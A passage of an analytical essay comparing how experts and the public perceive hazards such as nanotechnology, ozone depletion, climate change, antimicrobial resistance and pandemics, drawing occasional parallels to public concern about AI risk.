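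Smoking, obesity and inactivity harm many people after a long delay, which fits the profile of hazards that alarm experts more than the public. But they are also familiar and largely voluntary, and people can see whether they smoke or exercise. Voluntary and familiar risks inspire little dread, so the psychometric paradigm explains the public's relative calm at least as well as that profile does.

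The two groups put the hazards in similar orders. Krewski and colleagues measured the similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which for n hazards is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the ranks that the two groups gave a hazard. A value of 1 means identical orders, and 0 means no relationship. For the 30 hazards the squared differences add up to 1,148, which gives a correlation of 0.74. Two hazards account for more than half of that total. The public ranked natural health products last and the experts ranked them 9th, while waiting lists for health care were 6th for the public and 21st for the experts. Apart from a few such disagreements, the public had much the same priorities as the experts and simply rated most risks higher.

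Ranks and ratings can still lead to different conclusions about the same hazard. This table ranks hazards by the share of each group that called them a high risk.

| Hazard | Public rank | Expert rank | Gap by rank | Gap by average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette smoking | 1 | 1 | none | reversed |
| Natural health products | 30 | 9 | reversed | reversed |
| Flu epidemics | 20 | 15 | reversed | none |
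| Drinking alcohol | 18 | 14 | reversed | ordinary |
| Medical X-rays | 27 | 27 | none | ordinary |
| Pesticides | 10 | 17 | ordinary | ordinary |

Experts could not have ranked smoking higher than the public did, because the public ranked it first. Experts ranked alcohol higher than the public did, but the public gave it the higher rating, so the direction of the gap depends on whether ranks or ratings are compared.

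Expert rankings of X-rays also differed widely between studies. The American risk assessors of the 1970s ranked them 7th, far above the League, while the Canadian experts ranked medical X-rays 27th and rated them as less risky than the public did. The studies used different lists of hazards, which affects the ranks, and different experts. Physicians, who order X-rays for their patients, rated them as less risky than the toxicologists did.

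The Canadian public rated climate change a greater health risk than experts did, although it is usually cited as a hazard that alarms experts more. In a separate set of questions, the public gave it an average of 2.77 as a risk to Canadians' health and the experts gave it 2.41. The difference of 0.36 is about average for the 30 hazards. The experts also considered the health risks of climate change more uncertain than the public did. But these experts were physicians and toxicologists, not climate scientists, and a question about Canadians' health leaves out most of what climate scientists warn about. The gap between experts and the public can therefore depend on which experts researchers survey and which part of the danger they ask about.

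The Canadian experts may also have been unrepresentative of their professions. The researchers put questionnaires in 1,500 copies of a medical association's newsletter and received 75 back, a response rate of 5 percent. Toxicologists returned 50 of about 128 questionnaires. People with strong views on health risks may have been more likely to reply, and the results don't show which way this would have moved the averages.

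### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is the closest of these cases to AI. When researchers surveyed opinion about it in 2007, the technology was new, companies were already selling products that used it, and its developers expected large benefits. The experts in the main US survey were developing the technology themselves, whereas many risk studies survey professional risk assessors.

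Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, compared a telephone survey of 1,015 US adults with a postal survey of 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers, using identically worded questions. They searched more than 90,000 publications for the most cited US authors and wrote to about 1,000 of them, and roughly 40 percent replied. This is a much better sample of experts than most earlier comparisons had, though it covers leading researchers and leaves out almost all graduate students.

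The scientists were more hopeful than the public about benefits such as medical treatments and environmental cleanup. They were also less worried about five of the seven possible harms: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. They were more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists* reports that 20 percent of scientists and 15 percent of the public were concerned about pollution, while more than 30 percent of scientists and 20 percent of the public were concerned about new health problems.

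These reversed gaps were modest. If both groups were simple random samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference on pollution would run from about 0.3 to 9.7 percentage points, so the gap is only just distinguishable from chance. The interval for health would be roughly 5 to 15 points, so that difference is less likely to be due to chance. Only a minority of scientists expressed each concern, though it was a larger minority than among the public.

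Earlier the same year, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues had reported the opposite in Switzerland, where the public was more concerned than experts and industry (*Risks and nanotechnology*, 2007). They surveyed a quota sample of 375 laypeople and a convenience sample of 46 experts. Those 46 may differ from nanotechnology experts in general, and Swiss and American opinion may also have differed.

But the two results are compatible even without these explanations. An overall measure of concern can show an ordinary gap when some individual harms show a reversed one. The two American reversals were about 5 and 10 points. If the public had been ahead by 10 points on each of the other five harms, an invented figure, the average over all seven would have been

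(5 × 10 − 5 − 10) / 7 = 5

so the public would have been 5 points more worried on average. Scheufele and colleagues themselves found scientists generally less concerned about the risks. A researcher who reported only the average would have agreed with the Swiss study and missed the reversals on health and pollution.

Scheufele and colleagues trace those reversals partly to a debate that the public had barely noticed. In 2006 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering called for more research on how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. In the same year, a US environmental group urged the EPA to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles, and two retailers stopped mentioning nanotechnology in their descriptions of such products. These risks received little news coverage. A concern that began among specialists would look like this before it reached the public,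 but the survey covered only one point in time and cannot show whether this concern ever did.

The scientists were concerned largely because evidence was missing. Scheufele said they were claiming only that nobody had done the research, not that there were problems. Someone who thinks a harm is likely and someone who thinks it is unstudied can give the same survey answer, so experts may report more concern than the public because they know more about what remains unknown, without thinking the danger is greater.

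The harms that worried scientists more than the public were ones toxicologists could study in a laboratory. The public worried more about self-replicating robots, the item on the list most like a science-fiction catastrophe. If opinion about AI followed the same pattern, AI researchers would worry more than the public about technical failures they meet in their work and less about machines escaping human control. The comparison is imperfect because some AI researchers study loss of control as a technical problem, so for them it belongs in both categories.

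## Ozone depletion and climate change

In the 1990 poll, Americans worried more about ozone depletion than about climate change, although scientists had been the first to warn of both. The history of the two warnings helps explain the difference and gives some evidence on whether the public had once been less concerned about ozone than scientists were.

### The warning about spray cans

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a major cause of skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the ozone layer and damage it. According to Science News' *Freon*, the proposed mechanism was that ultraviolet light breaks up a CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom, which can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Rowland predicted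 that if CFC production kept growing by 9 percent a year, a tenth of the ozone layer would be gone within 50 years.

There is strong evidence that concern about ozone depletion began with specialists. Molina and Rowland used chemistry to identify the threat from CFCs before anyone had complained of an injury or measured ozone loss caused by them. Ozone had already become a political concern in the early 1970s, during the American debate over supersonic airliners, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, but that concern also depended on atmospheric science.

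The warning spread quickly. In November 1974 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. ELR's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) shows that the campaign stressed skin cancer from the start. Congress held its first hearing on the issue in December 1974 (Pielke and Betsill, 1997, *Policy for science for policy*). The manufacturer SC Johnson says that in 1975 it dropped CFCs from its sprays and advertised the decision in the *New York Times*.

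Consumers responded too. Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, writes that Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. An EPA press release, *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), reports a smaller drop in a different measure, CFC releases from aerosols. These fell 41 percent before the ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. If sales had more than halved and each can had held as much CFC as before, releases should have fallen by more than half. Some manufacturers had also switched propellants, which should have reduced releases further. Either the drop in demand was smaller than Sunstein's figure or it did not last until 1977.

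The drop in aerosol sales shows that many people had heard the warning and believed it enough to act. Even a large drop would not show that they were badly frightened, because shoppers could easily switch to a pump spray, so mild concern was enough.

Attention then faded. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, cites a United Nations history of press coverage between 1977 and 1985. The *New York Times* ran about 20 stories on ozone depletion in 1982, and ten leading newspapers together ran fewer than 20 in every other year. According to Kasperson, in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*, when pollsters asked Americans each year from 1983 to 1985 which environmental problems concerned them, air pollution came first and neither ozone depletion nor climate change appeared among the answers.

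### The Antarctic hole

In May 1985 British scientists reported in *Nature* that 40 percent of the ozone over Antarctica had disappeared in the southern spring of 1984. Atmospheric models had not predicted such a steep loss, and the team had at first suspected its instruments. Satellite readings then confirmed that the thinning covered an area the size of the continental United States.

Nobody on the ground could have perceived ozone depletion, so it clearly meets the definition of invisibility, but people could easily picture it. *Ozone Hole* (2019) points out that the word "hole" is a metaphor for a seasonal thinning. In The New Republic's *What the ozone scare can and can't teach us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap recalls that computer maps made the hole easy to show and that skin cancer was a dramatic effect. A hazard that people cannot perceive may therefore still be vivid to them, which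 helps explain why the public does not always stay calm about invisible hazards.

Skin cancer also complicates the third feature, diffuse and delayed victims. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if CFC use continued without controls. These victims fit the description, since many had not yet been born and nobody could have named the rest. Yet anyone could imagine getting skin cancer, and the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon says in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss* that people understood the connection.

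In some places the exposed population was easy to identify. Salon's *Life under the hole in the sky* (2000) describes hundreds of four-year-olds in southern Chile watching a seven-foot penguin mascot learn to use sunblock. Parents there knew their own children were exposed, though nobody could say which would become ill.

### Whether ozone ever had a reversed gap

The evidence that ozone depletion alarmed experts more than the public depends on the period. From 1974 to 1977, many consumers acted while scientists were still testing the hypothesis, and few scientists at first publicly supported the warning. The public may have been at least as worried as the average atmospheric scientist.

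The idea that ozone depletion alarmed experts more than the public is more plausible for 1977 to 1985, when the issue had largely left the news but specialists were still working on it. But people who did not mention ozone unprompted in polls from 1983 to 1985 might still have called it serious if asked directly. Experts may also have become less concerned, because a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought.

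Even after the ozone hole became news, the scientist Brooks thought the public was taking it too lightly. He wrote in the editorial *Wolf!* that people talked about the hole on aeroplanes and in back yards but apparently discounted its importance. Some asked why a loss over Antarctica mattered when Los Angeles had too much ozone, which confuses a protective layer high in the atmosphere with a pollutant at ground level. Others made the better objection that, even under pessimistic forecasts, ultraviolet radiation at high latitudes would rise only to about the level already found in the tropics. Brooks was giving his impression, and the people he described had at least thought about the subject.

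In a national Roper poll from December 1987 and January 1988, 47 percent of Americans called ozone destruction "very serious", but Pielke notes that it ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Atmospheric scientists were by then pressing for urgent controls, so the ranking is consistent with experts giving ozone a higher priority than the public did. By the 1990 poll, ozone ranked near the top.

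If experts were more alarmed than the public about ozone after 1985, the gap therefore seems to have been modest and to have lasted only a few years. This estimate is rough because the polls had no matching sample of experts, and Pielke acknowledged in an earlier version of his essay, in Dialogue Earth, that the opinion data on ozone were not comprehensive.

### How people came to hear of climate change

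Concern about climate change also began with scientists, but it took longer to spread. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, found that scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the American drought of summer 1988. Kasperson describes a 1982 poll in which fewer than half of Americans had heard or read anything about the greenhouse effect, and 12 percent thought it very serious. In 1986, 24 percent thought it very serious, but only after interviewers had explained what it was. In the 1987–88 Roper poll, 33 percent thought so, and the greenhouse effect ranked 24th of the 28 problems.

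People can feel a heatwave, but they cannot tell from the heat alone how much of it greenhouse gases caused. Tracing a harm to climate change takes statistics, so climate change is invisible in the second sense of the definition. Many people also could not name its cause. In a 1999 survey cited in Lorenzoni and Pidgeon's *Public Views on Climate Change*, only 11 percent of Americans identified burning fossil fuels as the main human contribution to warming, while 26 percent named ozone depletion as a main cause. In interviews from the early 1990s, people applied what they knew about ozone to climate change, blaming spray cans for warming or expecting warming to cause skin cancer.

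### A danger to other people

When asked whom climate change will harm, people tend to mention others first. In a 2004 survey, 52 percent of British respondents said it would have little or no effect on them. *The key role of causal explanation in the climate change issue* (Pongiglione, 2012) reports that in a survey from about 2010, 42 percent of Americans expected climate change to harm future generations "a great deal", but 31 percent expected no harm to themselves and another 22 percent expected only a little.

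These answers are partly correct. Lorenzoni and Pidgeon note that scientists also expect climate change to pose greater risks to poorer countries and later generations. A British respondent who thought most of the danger was to people in Bangladesh in 2080 might therefore agree with the experts about the facts and still worry less than they do. Teaching that person more climate science might not make them as worried as the experts.

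The pattern has exceptions. In a 2002 survey of 1,508 people in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, 21 percent felt highly threatened by climate change and 48 percent moderately threatened. Climate change worried respondents more than the survey's other risks, which included crime, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The researcher could not explain the result, because climate had received little news coverage beforehand and respondents had no recent severe weather to recall.

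### Serious, but seldom first

For decades, many people have considered global warming serious but ranked it below other problems, even other environmental ones. In a 1992 survey of 24 countries, more than 65 percent of people in nearly every country called it serious or somewhat serious. But it ranked among the most serious of ten environmental problems in only three countries, and at or near the bottom in ten others. In a 2003 Gallup poll, it ranked ninth of ten environmental worries among Americans.

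The contrast was sharper in Europe in 2009. Pongiglione reports that Europeans considered climate change the second most serious problem facing the world, but only 4 percent named the environment as a main concern for their country, and 5 percent as a problem in their personal lives. Some of the gap reflects the different scope of the questions, since a person can think a global problem will mostly affect other countries.

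The most recent evidence comes from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *Alone together* (2026) reports the results of more than 143,000 interviews in 140 countries and territories during 2025. Interviewers asked respondents whether climate change was a threat to people in their country over the next 20 years.

| Answer | 2019 | 2025 |
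|---|---|---|
| Very serious threat | 41% | 40% |
| Somewhat serious threat | 28% | 35% |
| Not a threat at all | 13% | 13% |
| Don't know | 18% | 11% |

Three in four adults called the threat at least somewhat serious, the highest share since the poll began in 2019. All of the increase was in "somewhat serious" answers, and it matched the fall in "don't know" answers. Much of the increase came from China, where Gallup had switched to online interviews by 2023, so the change in method may have contributed.

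Agreement that climate change is a threat has become broader worldwide but not stronger. In high-income countries, the share of people calling it a very serious threat fell from 54 to 49 percent over the same period. In eight of those countries, including Britain, Canada and Spain, the share fell by at least 10 percentage points between 2023 and 2025.

Climate change also remained low on the list when people named the greatest risks to their daily safety, behind road accidents, crime, personal health and the economy. But this wording favours immediate risks such as road accidents, and a person who expects climate change to do great harm in 15 years could sensibly leave it out. The result shows that climate change is not a prominent everyday worry, but is weaker evidence of how voters rank it as a political issue.

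The 2025 poll also included a question about what most other people in the country thought. In Portugal, 66 percent of respondents personally called climate change a very serious threat, but only 24 percent thought most people did. In the United States, the figures were 51 and 10 percent. Lloyd's Register Foundation concludes that many concerned people do not realise they are in a majority.

That is true of Portugal, but the comparison exaggerates the error elsewhere. In France, 49 percent called the threat very serious and 14 percent thought most people did. Since fewer than half did, respondents who said that most people did not were literally correct. Combining the "very serious" and "somewhat serious" answers removes most of the difference. In high-income countries, 79 percent were concerned, and 76 percent correctly thought that most others were too. People there seem to know that concern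 is common but underestimate how strong it is.

Such underestimates could help keep climate change a low priority, because people who think others care little may see no point in demanding action or making sacrifices. Unlike the theories based on emotion and memory, this explanation could apply even to someone who is very worried. Some research suggests that correcting the mistake increases support for climate policy, but the foundation notes that few studies have tested whether the effect lasts. The poll did not sample experts, so it cannot measure the current gap between experts and the public.

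### Ungar's comparison

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that the public engaged more readily with ozone depletion than with climate change because ozone had two advantages that climate change lacked. It came with "bridging metaphors", familiar images from popular culture that let people understand a technical problem without studying it. It also produced what he called a hot crisis, a sense of immediate and concrete danger that mattered in everyday life.

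The main image for the ozone layer was a shield. Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse* explains it through *Star Trek*, in which a spaceship is open to fatal attack when its shields fail. Journalists used the image too. Time's *Environment*, a story about spray cans, described ozone as a shield against the sun's "potentially deadly ultraviolet rays". Anyone who knew the image could understand that the ozone layer was failing and that the rays would reach people's bodies. Climate change was compared to a greenhouse, which is a harmless place.

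Polls from the period support the comparison. Concern about ozone depletion exceeded concern about climate change by 14 percentage points in the 1987–88 Roper poll, and by 12 points in both a 1989 British poll and the 1990 American poll. It was still slightly higher in a 2002 European survey. Confusion between the two problems may have narrowed these differences, since people who thought the ozone hole caused warming had reason to worry about both.

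The timing fits Ungar's account less well. Journalists and campaigners had linked ozone loss to skin cancer since 1974, and people already described the ozone layer as a shield in the 1970s, yet ozone was not among the problems Americans volunteered between 1983 and 1985. The images alone did not hold people's attention. Ungar's account also includes dramatic events, such as the discovery of the ozone hole, but that discovery may have mattered more than the shield metaphor.

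Ungar argued in *Social Scares and Global Warming* (1995) that countries might likewise need extreme events capable of causing a social scare before they made large cuts in emissions. Recent experience gives this idea little support so far. 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years on record, but the share of adults worldwide who called climate change a very serious threat was 39 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2025. Ungar could reply that a warm year is different from a sudden scare. To test that reply, researchers would need to define a scare by something other than its effect on public opinion.

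Critics have mostly asked whether public concern explains the political response. Pielke argues that it mattered little, because the United States had already signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting CFCs, when ozone ranked only 14th among environmental problems. Sunstein emphasises costs and benefits. The EPA estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits worth $3,575 billion for $21 billion in costs, in 1985 dollars, a far better bargain than the later climate treaty appeared to offer. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann, 2002) points instead to campaigning scientists and networks of policymakers. All three could be right about the treaty without contradicting Ungar's explanation of why people found ozone easier to understand and fear.

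A more direct problem for Ungar's explanation is that ozone depletion also had an easy remedy. Consumers could immediately stop buying aerosols that contained CFCs, and manufacturers had substitutes. In a 2008 poll on climate change, 34 percent of the Europeans who had taken no action said they wanted to act but did not know what to do. If people avoid thinking about dangers they feel unable to reduce, as Sandman argues, the easy remedy could have made ozone depletion easier to worry about. Comparing only two hazards cannot separate the effect of the remedy from the effects of the images, the bodily threat or the sudden discovery of the hole.

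Specialists were the first to identify both ozone depletion and climate change, neither hazard is visible, and both cause delayed harm spread across many people. However, people could picture the harm from ozone loss much more easily. Only for climate change did the public agree there was a problem without making it a priority over a long period, from the late 1980s to 2025. Public concern about ozone rose despite the three shared features, so those features alone cannot keep experts more alarmed than the public.

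## Antimicrobial resistance and pandemics

Doctors can rarely say that ozone depletion or climate change made a particular patient ill. Infectious diseases have identifiable patients, which makes the victims of a pandemic easier to notice once an outbreak has begun. The victims of antimicrobial resistance are usually still hard to notice.

### What people know about resistance

Concern about resistance began with specialists. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill bacteria could make them resistant. Many people still hear of the problem from doctors. In *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015), a World Health Organization survey of 9,772 people in 12 countries, 70 percent knew the term. Half of those had heard it from a doctor or nurse, and 41 percent from the media.

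WHO calls antibiotic resistance one of the biggest threats to global health, and most respondents agreed with a similar statement.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I worry about its effect on my health and my family's | 75% |
| Medical experts will solve it before it becomes too serious | 64% |
| It is one of the world's biggest problems | 63% |
| I am safe if I take my antibiotics correctly | 63% |
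| People like me can do little to stop it | 57% |

These answers leave little room for experts to rate resistance as more serious than the public does. But the survey did not make respondents choose between resistance and other problems, and WHO warns that they may have given the answers they thought were expected. At least 27 percent of respondents must have agreed both that resistance is one of the world's biggest problems and that experts will solve it in time. People who believe both have a good reason to leave the problem to others, even though they consider it serious.

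Three quarters of respondents to the survey also thought that the patient's body becomes resistant to antibiotics, when it is the bacteria that do. This misunderstanding makes the danger seem smaller, because it implies that people who rarely take antibiotics have little to fear. Resistant bacteria spread from person to person, so they can infect someone who has never taken an antibiotic, but 44 percent of respondents said that resistance is a problem only for people who take antibiotics regularly.

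Wellcome Trust's *Exploring the consumer perspective on antimicrobial resistance* (2015) shows the same misunderstanding. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the researchers interviewed 16 people and held focus groups with 66 more. Nobody could say what "AMR" stood for, and one participant thought it might be a soap. Most people assumed scientists would find a cure. The consultancy that ran these groups also helped write WHO's questionnaire, so the two studies are not fully independent.

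The groups then heard various arguments for taking resistance seriously. A forecast of 10 million extra deaths a year left them largely unmoved, as did a comparison with climate change, which most had already dismissed. They paid much more attention to named infections, such as MRSA and gonorrhoea, and to the risk of infection after a hip replacement. Wiener's idea of mass numbing would predict this, but some participants didn't believe the forecast and asked where the number came from. They had some reason to doubt it, since a later study forecast 1.91 million deaths caused by bacterial resistance in 2050, less than a fifth of the earlier figure, though the earlier figure also covered other kinds of microbe.

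The public is calm partly because many people don't understand resistance. When the researchers read out an explanation of it, often several times, many participants became worried, but within minutes some again thought that the body becomes resistant. Not all the specialists were alarmed either. One family doctor admitted giving antibiotics to patients who insisted on them, and another thought the local surgery had the problem under control.

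Newer surveys show that knowledge of antibiotics is still patchy. In the latest Eurobarometer on antibiotics, half of Europeans knew that the drugs do not work on viruses (European Commission, 2022), up from 43 percent reported four years earlier (EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2018). Only three in ten knew all four facts listed in a Greek news report, eKriti's *ΕΕ*, including that unnecessary use makes antibiotics ineffective. These questions test knowledge about using antibiotics, so the answers are little evidence of how much resistance worries people.

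Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, report that 41 percent of French adults surveyed in 2024 had never heard of antibiotic resistance. If asked an open question about health threats, the French public would probably appear less worried about resistance than experts. A direct question might not show this gap, because the question itself mentions the danger.

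### Why the deaths are hard to see

Researchers count deaths from resistance in two ways. Suppose that 2,000 people catch a resistant strain of an infection and 15 percent of them, or 300, die. These 300 deaths are *associated* with resistance. If a treatable strain would have killed 10 percent of the same patients, 200 of them would have died anyway, so only 100 deaths are *attributable* to resistance.

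Bacterial resistance was associated with an estimated 4.71 million deaths worldwide in 2021, of which 1.14 million were attributable to it. The University of Oxford (2024) says that resistance directly caused about 1.2 million deaths in 2019 and played a role in "a further 4.95 million", but the larger figure includes the smaller. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* correctly treats the smaller figure as part of the larger. Even the smaller 2019 figure was higher than the number of deaths from HIV/AIDS or from malaria.

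*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024), the source of the 2021 estimates, forecasts that attributable deaths will rise to 1.91 million a year by 2050 and associated deaths to 8.22 million. Among children under five, however, deaths fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care.

Few of these deaths appear in official statistics as deaths from resistance. Statistics offices usually classify a death by its underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events. If chemotherapy weakens a leukaemia patient's immune system and a resistant infection then kills the patient, the statistics will normally show a death from leukaemia. Even a death certificate that names the infection may not mention resistance, because resistance is a property of the microbe, not a disease.

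The researchers therefore had to estimate the total. They started with deaths involving sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and estimated how many came from each type of infection and each microbe. They then estimated how often the microbe was resistant and how much resistance raised the risk of death. They used statistical models for countries without data.

Such countries are common. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* reports that 48 percent of countries did not report to WHO's resistance surveillance system in 2023 and that about half of those that did could not produce reliable data, which leaves roughly a quarter with reliable figures. Europe has better data but also depends on estimates. *European Antibiotic Awareness Day (EAAD) 2022*, from the European Union's disease control agency, ECDC, uses data from 2016 to 2020 to estimate that resistant infections kill more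 than 35,000 people a year. The agency repeated that figure when it released its data for 2025, according to RTP's *Resistência a antibióticos mata 35 mil pessoas por ano, alerta centro europeu*.

Antimicrobial resistance meets the definition of invisibility because tracing a death to it takes a laboratory test and estimating the total takes a statistical model. Families see a relative die of cancer or of complications after surgery, so they may never learn that they have anything in common with other families who lost someone to a resistant infection. People with HIV, by contrast, have a diagnosis that they can name and campaign about.

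Antimicrobial resistance fits the feature of diffuse and delayed victims less neatly. Its victims are scattered, and nobody can say which prescriptions contributed to which death, perhaps years later and in another country. But although the harm can come long after the overuse of antibiotics, people are already dying of resistant infections, which can kill within days.

### Pandemic warnings before 2020

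Specialists warned of a pandemic shortly before COVID-19. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert panel convened by WHO and the World Bank, warned in *A World at Risk* that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. A month later the first Global Health Security Index gave countries an average score of about 40 out of 100 for their capacity to handle outbreaks, and found that none was fully prepared.

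The public also worried about infectious disease in those years. In a 2016 Pew Research Center poll, a majority of Americans called its rapid spread between countries a major threat, though more said so of the Islamic State group and of cyberattacks. In the 2004 Canadian surveys, a year after the respiratory disease SARS had killed 44 people in Canada, experts ranked flu epidemics a little higher than the public did but did not rate them significantly riskier. The evidence that infectious disease alarmed experts more than the public before 2020 is therefore modest, and it depends on measuring how high a priority people gave the hazard instead of how serious they thought it was.

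An outbreak can quickly raise public concern. In November 2014, 17 percent of Americans told Gallup that Ebola was the country's most urgent health problem, more than named cancer, although only a handful of people had caught it in the United States. A year later hardly anyone mentioned it. Most specialists considered a large American epidemic unlikely, so this was probably an example of the usual gap, in which the public worries more than experts do.

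Some people had also learned to discount the warnings. In the Wellcome Trust's groups, participants said that Ebola had not really affected London, and one man mocked the media for claiming that bird flu and then SARS were "going to kill us all". In Weber's terms, these people had been given a description of the danger, but in their own experience nothing had followed the warnings, which is weak evidence about a rare event.

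### Coronavirus and climate change in April 2020

*Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues, 2020) compares how Americans perceived COVID-19 and a slower danger, climate change. The researchers surveyed 3,203 American adults between 12 and 17 April 2020, when the virus was killing about 2,000 Americans a day, and randomly assigned each person to questions about one of the two hazards. Most questions were ratings from the psychometric paradigm, on seven-point scales.

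Respondents rated the coronavirus as only slightly more dreadful than climate change, and only slightly more threatening to humankind and to themselves. They thought scientists understood the virus less well. They also thought they could do more to slow it, and felt more responsible for doing so. An outbreak gives people simple things to do, such as staying at home, which may have reduced the sense of powerlessness that Sandman blames for inaction on distant catastrophes.

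The experiment also tested the *finite pool of worry*, the hypothesis that more concern about one hazard leaves less for others. At the end, a subgroup of 800 people chose which of six kinds of publicly funded research they supported, three on pandemics and three on climate change.

| Research supported | After coronavirus questions | After climate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research, average out of 3 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
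| Climate research, average out of 3 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| No climate research at all | 64% | 41% |

Respondents randomly assigned questions about the coronavirus or climate change gave more support to research on the hazard they had just been asked about. Because the assignment was random, the questions probably caused the difference. But no group answered neither set of questions, so the result cannot show whether thinking about the coronavirus reduced support for climate research or thinking about climate change increased it. Only a reduction would support the finite pool of worry hypothesis.

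The answers are also evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis. Respondents who supported more pandemic research tended to support more climate research too, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for political orientation. Some people may favour public research in general, which would produce the same correlation even if concern about one hazard didn't add to concern about the other. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that testing either idea properly would require following people over time. Their sample also included only internet users, who answered quickly in order to read an article.

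Perceived threat was the only rating that consistently predicted support for research on either hazard. Feeling well informed did not, after adjustment for the other ratings. This suggests that worry can increase support for preparation, at least when the preparation is research done by others.

### Concern after the emergency

The pandemic briefly made infectious disease a top priority. In April 2020, 45 percent of Americans named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll. By 2023 hardly anyone did. In the Pew Research Center's international surveys, the share of people who called infectious disease a major threat fell less, from about 69 percent in 14 countries in 2020 to 61 percent in 19 countries in 2022 and about 60 percent in 25 countries in 2025. In 2025 it ranked lowest of the five threats listed. The countries changed between surveys, so the trend is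 approximate.

Within a few years of a pandemic that had killed at least seven million people, the public thus again saw infectious disease as a threat but not a priority. Experience can evidently put a hazard at the top of the public's list of concerns, but even a pandemic on this scale did not keep infectious disease there. Part of the decline in concern was reasonable, since vaccines and immunity had made COVID-19 less dangerous. But that is no reason to worry less about the next pandemic, which a different virus could cause.

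The other features also depend on whether an outbreak is under way. Between outbreaks, no one knows who the victims of the next pandemic will be or when it will come. Once an outbreak starts, people fall ill within days of infection, a test identifies the cause, and families and newspapers can name the dead. Pandemics therefore fit the profile of reversed-gap hazards only between outbreaks.

Even during an outbreak, experts may expect more harm than the public does. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how many people in the United Kingdom would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median estimate was about 30,000 among the experts and 25,000 among the public. The official count was about 75,000, so the difference between the groups was small compared with how much both underestimated the deaths.

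### Whether fiction helped

Pandemics are a useful test of whether vivid stories make people take a hazard seriously. Many novels and films had depicted them before 2020, including Stephen King's novel *The Stand* and the 2011 film *Contagion*, which scientists had helped to make realistic. There had also been real pandemics, such as the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people.

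People seem to have watched *Contagion*, the best-known case, because they were already worried about a pandemic. Warner Bros. said the film rose from 270th among its older titles in December 2019 to second in the first months of 2020, after the COVID-19 outbreak had begun. The film may also have worried its original audience, but measuring that would have required polling the same people before and after they saw it.

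There is slightly more evidence about preparedness, though it mostly concerns how prepared individuals are. In *Pandemic practice* (2021), Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed about 310 people early in the pandemic. Fans of films about zombies, alien invasions and the end of the world reported being better prepared than others. The films may have let them rehearse a crisis, or people who like to plan for disasters may also enjoy such films. Feeling ready for an epidemic is also different from supporting the laboratories and stockpiles a country needs.

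Stories may have had more effect through a few powerful readers. Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, about a terrorist with an engineered virus, reportedly alarmed President Bill Clinton, who then pressed for better defences against biological attack. The threat in the novel came from a human enemy, the kind of danger that Gilbert's theory predicts people will find alarming. In 2005 President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and later that year asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another one, though he also had other reasons, since bird flu was spreading in Asia at the time.

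Pandemic fiction did not prevent the low preparedness scores of 2019, and there is little sign that it raised public concern between outbreaks. Most people could picture a pandemic, which weakens the idea that people neglect rare catastrophes only because they cannot picture them. People may have lacked a reason to think that a pandemic would happen to them soon. The same could be true of AI disasters, which films have also depicted vividly. Such films alone are not proof that the public will worry about catastrophic AI risk or that governments will prepare for it.

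## Nuclear power, genetically modified food and other technologies that experts judged safer

The four features would explain little if hazards that worry the public more than they worry experts also had them. Nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food are the best-known examples of this more common pattern. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 88 percent of American scientists but only 37 percent of the public said GM food was safe to eat. Pesticide residues and food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill microbes and insects, have also usually worried the public more than experts.

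### Nuclear power

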